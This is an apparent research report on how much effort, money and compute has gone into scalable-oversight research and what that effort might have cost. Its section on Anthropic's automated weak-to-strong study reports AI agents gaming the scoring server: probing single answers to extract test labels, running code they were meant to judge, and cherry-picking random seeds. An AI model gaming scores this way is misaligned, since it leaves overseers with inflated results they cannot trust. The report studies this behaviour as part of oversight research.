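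OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship in 2026, with a monthly stipend and support for computing. The company lists "agentic oversight" among its priorities, which could mean supervising agents whose work people cannot judge or monitoring ordinary ones. No cohort size was found for this fellowship either.

### Part-time volunteers

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) runs three-month remote projects. It grew from 46 projects in spring 2025 (*Apply now to SPAR*) to more than 130 in spring 2026 (*SPAR Spring 2026*). Its participants are part-time volunteers, so the project count overstates its size relative to MATS.

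*Mentor*, an advertisement for the programme, lists typical commitments of 5 to 20 hours a week for participants and 2 to 10 for mentors. One participant therefore contributes 0.03 to 0.13 FTE-years in three months, so roughly two to seven participants contribute as much time as one MATS fellow does in 12 weeks.

If each of the 130 projects had two participants and 7% of the projects were on oversight, the participants would contribute between 0.6 and 2.3 FTE-years to oversight research in one round. Almost none of this would appear in grant records, because participants receive no stipend.

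### Changing labels

Sorting fellows by the name of their stream can produce serious errors. MATS's page for one stream, *OpenAI Safety Team*, lists 18 mentors and labels 17 of them "Scalable Oversight", including a specialist in detecting Mac malware and a programme manager. Another cohort's page for the same stream lists the same 18 people with more specific labels, none of which is "Scalable Oversight".

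Only two of the mentors' biographies mention scalable oversight by name. Micah Carroll's lists it as an interest, and Sam Arnesen's describes earlier work on it, including training models to win debates. The biographies give a more believable picture than counting labels, which would show a fall from 17 oversight mentors to none.

Some streams also cover too many topics for their names to show what a fellow worked on. One MATS "megastream" includes scalable oversight, AI control, security and model welfare. Its fellows hear dozens of researchers pitch projects, spend about a week trying some out, and then state their preferences. Several mentors may share a project. The only reliable way to classify these fellows is to look at the work they eventually did and split the time of anyone who worked on more than one topic.

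### Double counting

Fellows' papers are even easier to count twice. MATS credits its summer 2024 cohort with contributions to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which won a best paper award at ICML that year. Anthropic lists the same paper as a collaboration between its own mentors and outside researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund also provided computing money for debate experiments by Akbir Khan, the paper's lead author.

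The dates don't fit the summer cohort either. ICML took place in July 2024, so most of the work must have been finished before those fellows arrived. Attributing the paper to their ten weeks would assign its cost to the wrong year.

Many mentors are permanent staff at AI companies and are already included in those companies' headcounts. The cost of a fellowship should include their hours, but adding those hours to a staff total would count them twice. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows later joined the company full-time, so someone who joined mid-year could also be counted twice, as a fellow and as an employee.

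The stipends may also come from grants that have already been counted. Open Philanthropy helped to fund MATS, and in 2023–24 a separate organisation, AI Safety Support, paid the fellows. Adding up all three organisations' spending could count the same dollar three times.

### Fellows compared with permanent staff

A rough annual figure for the narrow count is possible if two MATS cohorts like that of summer 2025 stand for a year. The higher MATS figure below includes the six-month extensions from the example, and the Anthropic figures spread its fellows' work over a year and a half:

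two MATS cohorts: 1.9 to 4.9 FTE-years

one year of Anthropic fellows: 3.1 to 7.4 FTE-years

one SPAR round: 0.6 to 2.3 FTE-years

total: 5.6 to 14.6 FTE-years

At the rates above, stipends and computing for the MATS and Anthropic fellows would cost between $1.4 million and $3.4 million a year. That is a modest sum, but the fellows' labour is not small compared with the 8 to 40 FTEs estimated for three oversight agendas in 2025. Adding their labour to that estimate would probably overstate the total, because Arb Research built its list of agendas around published work, and some of the people it counted may have been fellows.

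## Computing power: company pledges and the cost of single experiments

No AI company publishes how much computing power it uses for oversight research. The largest public figure comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023. The most precise figures come from single experiments, some of which cost less than a researcher earns in a week. Computing makes up nearly half the cost of an Anthropic fellow, and a company's permanent researchers may use far more computing power.

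### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the new Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

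The words "to date" limit the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives the company's capacity, measured by the electricity its computers draw, as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, which would have been 7% of OpenAI's capacity in 2024 and 2% in 2025.

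OpenAI never put a dollar value on the pledge, but its later spending allows a rough estimate. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Scaling the total back to 2023 by capacity gives:

$6.8 billion × (0.2 ÷ 0.6) = about $2.27 billion a year

A fifth of that is about $450 million. It is unclear whether OpenAI owed this amount once or every year. One of Kahn's sources for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) said the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%, and described three possible interpretations.

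| Reading of the pledge | Value in the first year | Value over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | $450 million | $1.8 billion |
| 5% a year | $113 million | $450 million |
| 1% or 2% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | $23–45 million | $450 million |

These values could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI's figures are based on documents for investors that included projections for the end of 2024, and a unit of capacity may have cost more or less in 2023. "Secured" could also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would raise all the values in the table.

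### What the team received

By May 2024 Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

The Superalignment team got its computing power through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. One source said the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, although the team published its first weak-to-strong results in December 2023.

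Leike gave a similar account in public after resigning. He wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that this had made its research harder and harder.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. They thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. The sixth said the shortage went back to the team's first months. By either account, the team received far less than an equal yearly share of the 20%, but none of the sources gave a figure.

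OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. That summer, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of senators asked whether the company would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. OpenAI replied that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not one team, and that it was still honouring it. Altman repeated on social media that at least 20% would go to "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported. Neither statement included the amount of computing power safety researchers had received.

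The original wording partly supports OpenAI. The company called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute, so the team was never entitled to the full 20%. But the pledge was for aligning superintelligence, and the same announcement described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Counting that work towards the 20% would make the pledge much easier to keep.

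OpenAI also has until July 2027 to fulfill its pledge. Under the third reading in the table, it could have provided very little computing power so far and still meet the pledge, which makes the pledge almost impossible to check before the deadline.

Disbanding the team removed the most obvious place to look for spending on computing power, which is harder to trace when many teams share it. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that Google and Meta had also spread safety staff across their organisations, and that all the companies defended this as better than keeping the work separate. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to ensure that safety work gets resources.

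### Why the pledge cannot count as spending

Counting $450 million or $1.8 billion as spending on oversight research would treat a pledge as money spent. According to the available evidence, OpenAI had delivered only a small part of what it pledged when the team closed. Either figure would also include work on other subjects. The narrow count covers only two of the five areas in OpenAI's plan for the team, scalable oversight and generalization from tasks people can judge to tasks they cannot. The other three were robustness, automated interpretability and adversarial testing.

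Leaving the computing power out altogether would also be a mistake. Suppose the team received 1% of OpenAI's 2023 capacity for the ten months it existed, a share made up for illustration, and used two-fifths of it on the two oversight areas:

$2.27 billion × 1% × (10 ÷ 12) × (2 ÷ 5) = about $7.6 million

That is not far below the $9 million to $10 million in charitable oversight grants identified up to 2024. A very small share of one company's computing power could therefore be worth nearly as much as all those grants. The actual share is unknown, so no total for oversight research can be precise until at least one large company publishes its internal allocations.

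### An automated study of weak-to-strong training

Anthropic has published the cost of one oversight experiment, an attempt to have AI agents do the research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find the best way to train a larger model on a small model's judgements of which of two chatbot answers is better.

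Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, with tools for training models, a forum for sharing findings with the other eight agents, and code storage. It sent its trained model's answers to a remote server, which returned a score, the performance gap recovered. The agents never saw the correct labels. Each received a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, and chose what to try.

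Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, with a combined 800 hours of work. The agents' work cost roughly $18,000 in model training and Claude usage, or about $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favored the agents. The researchers were adjusting published methods, while the agents could invent new ones, started with the researchers' code, and could check their score as often as they liked. Still, 0.97 is close to the maximum, and several of the agents' methods worked even though Wen and colleagues had expected those directions to fail.

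Varied starting directions seem to have mattered as much as the number of hours. Without them, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, and their final score fell just short of three times the researchers', according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed sequence of steps also made the agents perform worse, because they could no longer run a quick, small test before committing to a long one.

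### How the agents cheated

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, one agent ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer, because that answer was usually correct. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge to see whether they worked. Others identified which language model had written each program and used that as a clue to whether the program was correct.

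The agents also exploited the scoring server by changing their answer to one test question, leaving the rest alone and checking whether the score went up. If it did, the new answer was right. They used this method to extract the answers to the five questions they were least sure about. They also trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the version that happened to score best, and built the next model on it.

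Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the old ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, about ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers used the chat data for the main experiment because it was the hardest to cheat on, and Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating.

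Testing the methods on data the agents had never used is a better check. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding model worse.

### The test on a production model

The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The score rose by half a point, which was within random noise.

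Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method. According to the fuller account by Wen and colleagues, it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, while a different method reached 0.97. The method estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each example and compares the teacher's label with the strong model's initial prediction. It corrects the label where the teacher looks unreliable, trains on the corrected labels, and repeats. On Anthropic's production data, the strong model's initial predictions were too weak a signal to correct much.

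The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* presents this as the study's major limitation, and it is a serious one for judging whether cheap experiments lead to methods that companies use. But the result comes from a single trial of one idea, with one simple method of eliciting the model's preference. Wen and colleagues suspect that a richer method, such as letting the model reason before it chooses, would have worked better, though nobody appears to have published a test of this.

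A later Anthropic study had more success at full scale on a different problem. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to reduce known faults, such as deception and flattery, in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 could measure each fault on public benchmarks, so the study shows that automated work can transfer to a large model but is weaker evidence about supervising models on tasks that nobody can mark.

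In the later study, a monitoring model detected cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%), though it may have missed some. We found no dollar cost for the 60-hour run.

### The cost of one training run

Most weak-to-strong experiments consist of many short training runs. In the automated study, the weak model had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the strong one had 4 billion. Each run took less than two hours. Wen and colleagues do not state how many chips a run used, but at Epoch AI's typical rate of $2 an hour for an H100, a common AI chip, the cost is easy to bound:

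one chip: 2 hours × $2 = at most $4

eight chips: 2 hours × 8 × $2 = at most $32

Calculating the performance gap recovered takes at least three runs, one each for the teacher, the student and the ceiling. Three runs cost $12 on one chip, and researchers can reuse the teacher and ceiling runs when they test the next method. Some methods need more runs, such as one of the agents' best, which involved training 16 versions of the student and combining their answers. That would cost up to $64 if each version took no longer than an ordinary run.

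The same prices allow a rough estimate of how the $18,000 was spent. If each agent had kept one chip busy the whole time, the chips would have cost $1,600, and Claude would have accounted for most of the rest. With eight chips per agent, the chips would have cost $12,800.

For a fixed amount of training data, computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with 400 billion parameters would cost about a hundred times as much to train as one with 4 billion. A $4 run would become a $400 run, and probably cost more in practice because the larger model has to be split across many chips.

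Prices also depend on who is paying. Data Center Dynamics reported that in 2024 Microsoft charged OpenAI about $1.30 an hour per "server" of A100s, an older chip. That must be the price of one chip, because *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* gives $10.30 an hour for a server with eight. Any estimate that used $1.30 as the price of a whole server would be too low by a factor of eight. Microsoft's public prices for the same server ran from $13.64 to $27.20 an hour, so a university group could have paid up to 2.6 times as much as OpenAI for an identical experiment.

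### The cost of a debate study with human judges

The main expense in debate experiments with human judges is people's time rather than computing power. In a 2023 study at New York University, human debaters argued about a text that the judge had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time with two debaters and 74% with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, which avoids the expense of human debaters.

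No totals for judges' hours and pay turned up for either study, or for a similar one from 2025 or 2026. A cost can still be worked out from the number of judgements that such a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements in each group is about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

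For accuracies of 85% and 75%, n is about 250, so the study needs 500 judgements. Suppose each takes half an hour and judges earn $30 an hour, both assumed figures:

judges: 500 × 0.5 hours × $30 = $7,500

If people also do the arguing, and each spends an hour reading the text and writing, 250 debates take 500 hours and 250 sessions with one adviser take another 250:

debaters and advisers: 750 hours × $30 = $22,500

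The whole study then costs $30,000. If AI systems write the arguments, it costs $7,500 plus the price of running the models. Higher pay or longer debates would raise the total in proportion.

The size of the effect matters more than either. If debate raised accuracy only from 75% to 80%, each group would need about 1,090 judgements, and the study with human debaters would cost around $130,000. A team that finds no benefit in a small study may have had too few judges to see one. The formula treats every judgement as independent, but one person usually judges many debates, so a real study would need somewhat more judgements.

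### Computing against salaries

In a hypothetical weak-to-strong project, two researchers work for six months and carry out 500 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. At the rate of an Anthropic fellow's stipend, about $200,000 a year each, the two researchers would together cost $200,000. The runs would cost at most $2,000 if each used one chip, about 1% of the project's total cost, or at most $16,000 if each used eight, about 7%.

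The same 500 runs on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $200,000, as much as employing the researchers. Anthropic's budget for its fellows suggests a similar balance between computing and staff costs. Each fellow has $15,000 a month for computing, so two could spend $180,000 in six months. At $2 an hour per H100, one fellow's budget would keep about ten of the chips running day and night. That could support experiments well beyond small models, though no record shows how much of the money fellows use.

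Companies as a whole spend much more on computers than on people. Data Center Dynamics put OpenAI's 2024 staff costs at perhaps $1.5 billion for 1,500 employees, while Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $5 billion on research computing. Applying that ratio of more than three to one to oversight researchers would almost certainly overstate their computing costs, because the company-wide figure includes training the products. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending, so a similar comparison isn't possible for that company.

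AI agents could change the balance. A fellow's stipend and computing budget come to about $183 per working hour, roughly eight times the $22 for an agent. At the fellow's rate, the agents' 800 hours would have cost $146,000. But an hour of an agent's work is not worth the same as an hour of a person's. The two researchers who tuned the earlier methods would have cost only $7,700 at a fellow's stipend, so the agents cost more in total, though little for the amount of work they did.

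The $18,000 also excludes most of the project. Wen and colleagues put "substantial effort" into building test data that was hard to cheat on, made many development runs, and ran a second team of nine agents without separate starting directions. If the five authors spent a combined six months of full-time work on the project, their time would have cost $100,000 at a fellow's stipend, more than five times the price of the successful run. The six months is a guess, but anyone repeating the study on a new problem would need to do similar preparation.

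If agents took over half of the 2,080 working hours in the two-person project and needed the same number of hours as people, they would cost $23,000 and save $100,000 in stipends. People would still account for about four-fifths of the cost. But at $22 an hour, a team would probably buy more agent time than that. With ten times as many agent-hours, the agents would cost $229,000 and the people $100,000, so most of the money would go on computing.

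How far this goes depends on how much checking people still have to do. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. They expect the bottleneck to move to designing good tests, and the agents' cheating suggests that test design will stay slow for a while. It also depends on whether results can be scored automatically. Weak-to-strong training results can be, but a proof that debate leads to honest answers, or a judgement about whether a debate experiment resembles real use, is much harder to grade that way.

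Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. The figure covers all of OpenAI's research, and nobody has published how much went to oversight. Headcounts and grant records won't include most spending on agents, so two oversight teams of the same size may soon be doing very different amounts of work.

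## From spending to opportunity cost

Headcounts and grant records overlap, so people and dollars have to stay in separate rows, and a cost estimate should include only one of them.

### The combined figures

The table uses the narrow count throughout. "No data" marks work that probably took place but that nobody has measured.

| | 2018–2020 | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, in FTE-years | no data | 6–17 (2023 only) | 27–140 |
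| Fellows, in FTE-years | no data | no data | 11–28 |
| All people, without overlap | no data | 6–17 (2023 only) | 27–168 |
| Charitable grants, except Resolution | $2.2–4.3 million | $1.4–5.5 million | $4.1–14.2 million |
| Programmes backed by companies and governments | none found | none found | $1.3–25.7 million |
| Anthropic's fellows | none | none | $1.8–4.2 million |
| All money above, without overlap | $2.2–4.3 million | $1.4–5.5 million | $7.2–44.1 million |
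| Resolution, mostly unspent | none | none | $21.6–80 million |
| Companies' own salaries and computing | no data | no data | no data |

The staff figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the estimates for particular research agendas, which added up to 11 to 60 FTEs in 2024 and 8 to 40 in 2025. No estimates turned up for 2026, so the table repeats the 2025 figures. For 2023, it counts the two people then researching how to supervise AIs that improve other AIs, plus half a year of work by the 20 to 30 people on OpenAI's Superalignment team. The low figure assumes that the team spent two-fifths of its time on oversight, and the high figure assumes that it spent all of it.

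The true totals could exceed even the high figures, which leave out company teams of unknown size. Arb Research also lists two related agendas that could count as scalable oversight. It estimates that 15 to 30 FTEs build AI tools that explain other AIs, and that 2 to 20 train models to describe their own workings. The table excludes both because they are closer to interpretability than to judging a model's answers. Including them would raise the 2025 range from 8–40 to 25–90 FTEs.

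The only evidence for 2018–2020 is one commenter's guess that OpenAI's early alignment team had 5 to 10 people. Three years of their work would be 15 to 30 FTE-years, but some of it went into RLHF, which the narrow count leaves out.

The fellows' row covers two MATS cohorts a year for three years, all of Anthropic's cohorts and one round of SPAR. Some of these people may already be in the staff estimates. The low end of the combined row assumes that all of them are, and the high end assumes that none are. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the whole technical AI safety field at 600 FTEs, or 1,800 FTE-years over three years if its size stayed constant. Oversight's share of that would be between 1.5% and 9%.

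In the first period, the charitable money went to Ought. The low figure includes half of it, because two of the four jobs Ought planned to fill in 2018 were in research. The middle period includes Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards and its four smaller oversight grants, some of which may belong in 2024. The last column includes 2% to 7% of the same funder's technical safety grants for 2024 and 2025. Resolution's grant is the only evidence of how much of the funder's 2026 money went to oversight.

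The money rows exclude MATS stipends because Open Philanthropy helped fund MATS. Resolution has its own row because no company has yet had a chance to adopt its results.

The largest gap is in the bottom row. The 27 to 168 FTE-years in the last column would cost $5 million to $34 million at an Anthropic fellow's stipend of about $200,000 a year, or $27 million to $168 million at OpenAI's average staff cost in 2024 of about $1 million per employee. Much of the spending on oversight may therefore be missing from the money rows, which makes FTE-years the better measure of effort.

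### The formula

The opportunity cost depends on four inputs:

loss = E × u × m × (1 − r)

E is the effort, u is the share of it that produced nothing a company adopted, and m is the share of that unused effort that could have moved to the alternative. The last input, r, is the value of a year of oversight work divided by the value of a year of the alternative. If r is 0.3, an oversight researcher achieves 30% as much in a year as the same person would have achieved working on the alternative.

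Suppose E is 40 FTE-years, u is 0.8, m is 0.5 and r is 0.3:

40 × 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 11.2 FTE-years

No company used the results of 32 of the 40 FTE-years, and the people behind 16 of those could have done other work. Those 16 FTE-years of oversight work were worth 4.8 FTE-years of the alternative, so the loss is 11.2 FTE-years. These inputs only illustrate the arithmetic, and the next table varies them one at a time.

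| Input | Range | Loss in FTE-years |
|---|---|---|
| E | 27 to 168 | 7.6 to 47 |
| u | 0.5 to 1 | 7 to 14 |
| m | 0.1 to 0.9 | 2.2 to 20.2 |
| r | −0.5 to 2 | 24 to −16 |

A negative r means the work did harm. At an r of 1, moving the researchers would have made no difference. Above 1, the loss is negative. For example, at an r of 1.5 it is −8, so moving them would have wasted the equivalent of 8 FTE-years.

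Over these ranges, r changes the result most, by 40 FTE-years, but E is close behind. The ranges for u, m and r are judgements, and slightly different ones would put E first. More importantly, whether there was a loss at all depends on r. E affects only the size of a loss, so even a perfect headcount would not show whether one occurred.

E and u also have to describe the same body of work. Using the broad count of nearly 600 FTEs while keeping u at 0.8 would make the loss about 15 times as large as in the example, most of it from RLHF.

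### What companies have adopted

AI feedback is the clearest case of an oversight idea that has been used to train deployed models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that Anthropic has used Constitutional AI in its Claude models. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a similar approach in Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values. Constitutional AI is only in the broad count, so its success lowers u there but doesn't change the narrow figure.

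Model-written critiques do affect the narrow figure. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that reads proposed code changes and comments on likely bugs. It can search the whole codebase and run programs. Its developers accepted some missed bugs to reduce false alarms, because engineers bypass a tool that wastes their time.

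The model reviews every code change proposed inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day for outside users. Programmers change their code after about 53% of its comments. When the code comes entirely from OpenAI's coding agent, the figure is 46%.

This is a small version of the million-line problem, in which a person has to approve more code than anyone can read. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz presents the reviewer as scalable oversight in practice and recalls spending an hour on a comment that looked wrong before finding that it was right. The example has limits as evidence, though, because the reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, which could learn to write code that evades its own checks. An engineer with an hour can also still settle most disputes, which won't be true when the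 system is far more capable than its users.

The reviewer's history shows why u is hard to estimate. An earlier OpenAI critic, CriticGPT, came out of the Superalignment team's oversight research. According to Trębacz and colleagues, CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment, but it shaped the methods behind the deployed reviewer. Counting only deployed systems would classify CriticGPT as unused research, which seems wrong.

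Companies probably use critiques in training as well. OpenAI uses automated checks when it trains its coding models, and tunes the checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving said he believes that since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, companies have shown models the results of tasks, asked them to judge those results, and trained on the judgements. Irving did not work at a company during that period and is not certain.

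A related practice is to turn written marking criteria, or rubrics, into training rewards. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) cites several examples, including work by the team behind the Chinese model Kimi. Most of this work belongs in the broad count, unless the rubric helps people supervise answers they couldn't have judged alone.

Searches for this report found no record of a company using debate, full amplification or weak-to-strong training in a deployed model. Anthropic has published one production test of a weak-to-strong method, which found no clear gain.

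The 14 pieces of narrow research identified for 2025 allow a crude check on u. Judging by their titles, only one is about critiques. If critiques are the only narrow idea in use, u is 13 ÷ 14, or 0.93. That is probably too high, because the list is a selection and leaves out company engineering such as the code reviewer. The exact value doesn't matter much, since raising u from 0.7 to 0.95 in the worked example raises the loss only from 9.8 to 13.3 FTE-years. The value of u can also fall over time, for example if a company adopts debate in 2028 and so puts earlier research to use.

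### Whether the money could have gone elsewhere

For charitable money, m depends on the year. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote before its 2025 call for proposals that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving, and that technical grantmakers were hard to hire. When the funder looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. A dollar that Open Philanthropy did not spend on oversight in those years might have stayed in the bank, so the cost of such a grant was mostly that it left less money for later years.

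The shortage of grantmakers continued into 2026. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026), who works on one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, writes that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) also expects grantmaking capacity to lag behind the field's growth, and recommends having part-time grantmakers with specialist knowledge distribute smaller sums.

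Staff numbers fit this account. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 70 people working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, which expects to give $1 billion in 2026, or about $14 million per person. Longview Philanthropy expects to give $350 million with 13 people, or about $27 million per person. The OpenAI Foundation has two people for an expected $250 million, or $125 million per person.

Several readers of lukeprog's post doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that could make good use of an extra $10 million. lukeprog replied that some groups with funding gaps want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, some would spend the extra money below its standard, and others are waiting in its queue. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that there was one grantmaker for every 28 people in the field, which seemed like plenty. A Coefficient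 Giving grantmaker answered that the better comparison was with the people who could enter the field if someone funded them.

If grantmakers' time was the scarce resource, small oversight grants may have cost more than their face value. A grantmaker who directs $30 million over 2,080 working hours awards about $14,400 an hour, so spending 20 hours (an assumed figure) on a $100,000 university grant would displace $288,000 of other grants. Grantmakers probably awarded less per hour when Open Philanthropy made its university grants, so the actual cost was likely lower, but counting only the dollars awarded would leave it out entirely.

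By later in 2026, the constraint had loosened. Coefficient Giving now asks for only one active sign-off besides the main investigator's on a typical grant, and it approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Resolution's grant took six weeks, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving also had large alternatives to fund. Its staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which works on AI control. The funder now reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Money for oversight therefore has a higher m in 2026 than a few years earlier.

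### Whether the people would have moved

A shortage of people makes researchers' time more valuable, but it doesn't mean that oversight researchers would otherwise have done other safety work. At most 37% of the MATS fellows in one cohort would have spent those months on alignment research without the programme. The Alignment Project drew in economists and mathematicians, many of whom would presumably have stayed in their own disciplines otherwise. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* gives the example of Daniel Murfet, one of its scientific leaders, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct alignment research.

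Other researchers clearly can move between employers and topics. Irving has worked on several kinds of safety research at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and now Resolution. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving argued that many safety researchers at companies should leave for governments or non-profits, where fewer people do such work and each additional researcher makes a bigger difference. Irving said that these researchers often see themselves as the only person pursuing a particular agenda, but that most have broad knowledge that would be useful elsewhere.

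Irving also expects a company to replace some of the lost work when a researcher leaves. Oversight then loses less than one person's work while the alternative gains a full person, so the benefit of moving someone is larger than the formula implies. But if the company takes the replacement from another safety team, the loss only moves to a different topic.

To see how the groups combine, suppose permanent staff did 25 of the 40 FTE-years and 60% of their time could have moved, while fellows did the other 15 and 37% of theirs could:

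(25 × 0.6 + 15 × 0.37) ÷ 40 = 0.51

The 60% is a guess, and the fellows' figure comes from a single cohort. Still, m would be close to 1 only if nearly every oversight researcher could have had another safety job and wanted it. For computing power inside companies, m is probably much lower, because the obvious alternative use is developing the next product.

### What the work was worth

Some of the critics' best evidence comes from debate research itself. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answer. Dishonest debaters learned to make a long, plausible argument with a flaw that neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that something was probably wrong, and the dishonest one would ask where the flaw was. Barnes and colleagues had fixed earlier loopholes but got stuck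 on this one.

Irving knows of no good solution and thinks the same problem could affect amplification, Constitutional AI or any other oversight method once models do work that people can't reliably check. Current models can also sustain only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy drops, so experiments on them may reveal little about systems that could argue for hours.

Some critics would object to this research even if the methods worked. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* opposes building systems that need such supervision. It also questions the defence that somebody else would do the research anyway, because one person's refusal can sometimes help to change a norm. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a critic who says financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".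 On these views, r is close to zero or negative, and adoption by a company does not improve it.

Defenders start with what happens without better supervision. In Irving's example from the board game Go, a model trained only to beat one weak opponent learns tricks that work on that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. A model trained to please a judge of fixed ability may likewise learn what gets past that judge. If developers keep making models more capable, they also have to improve the supervision.

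Irving also believes that the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of scalable oversight, alongside character training and monitoring. If those companies are going to depend on it, experiments that show where it breaks are valuable even when the method being tested fails, and Barnes's experiments look like a success. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* calls this general approach, in which smarter AI systems help people to supervise, probably the closest thing to a plausible plan.

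Even *Quick thoughts* suggests a use for the methods on tasks that people can judge. A developer could require that both unaided people and people with AI help conclude that a system is safe before deploying it. A defender could also count the value of having a method ready before anyone needs it, and of training researchers. On these views, r could be well above 1.

Nobody has measured r, and the two sides disagree partly because they expect different futures. Someone who expects companies to build superhuman systems whatever critics say will put a high value on knowing how to supervise them. A person who thinks companies can still be stopped from building them, or that supervision will fail when it matters, has good reason to prefer almost any other safety work.

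The value of r also changes with the number of people already working on a problem. Suppose the first 20 FTE-years have an r of 1.2, because somebody needs to find the main obstacles, and the next 20 have an r of only 0.2. With u at 0.8 and m at 0.5:

first 20: 20 × 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − 1.2) = −1.6 FTE-years

next 20: 20 × 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 6.4 FTE-years

The total loss is 4.8 FTE-years, but cutting the whole effort would have been a mistake. The best decision would have been to do the first half and move the second half to other work. Funders usually decide whether to pay for a little more or a little less oversight research, but much of the debate about wasted effort is about whether to fund all of it or none.

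### Whether companies would have paid anyway

For an outside funder, the value of a grant also depends on what AI companies would have done without it. Delaney and colleagues looked at three commercial reasons to do safety research: reputation, regulation and usefulness. All three favour work on human feedback. RLHF and AI feedback make chatbots more helpful, less offensive and less likely to produce output that the law may prohibit, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes.

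Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore what companies are likely to do may waste money by duplicating it. This is a serious concern for grants in the broad count. For example, a charity that paid in 2022 for a slightly better way to collect human ratings was probably funding something that OpenAI or Anthropic had strong reasons to develop.

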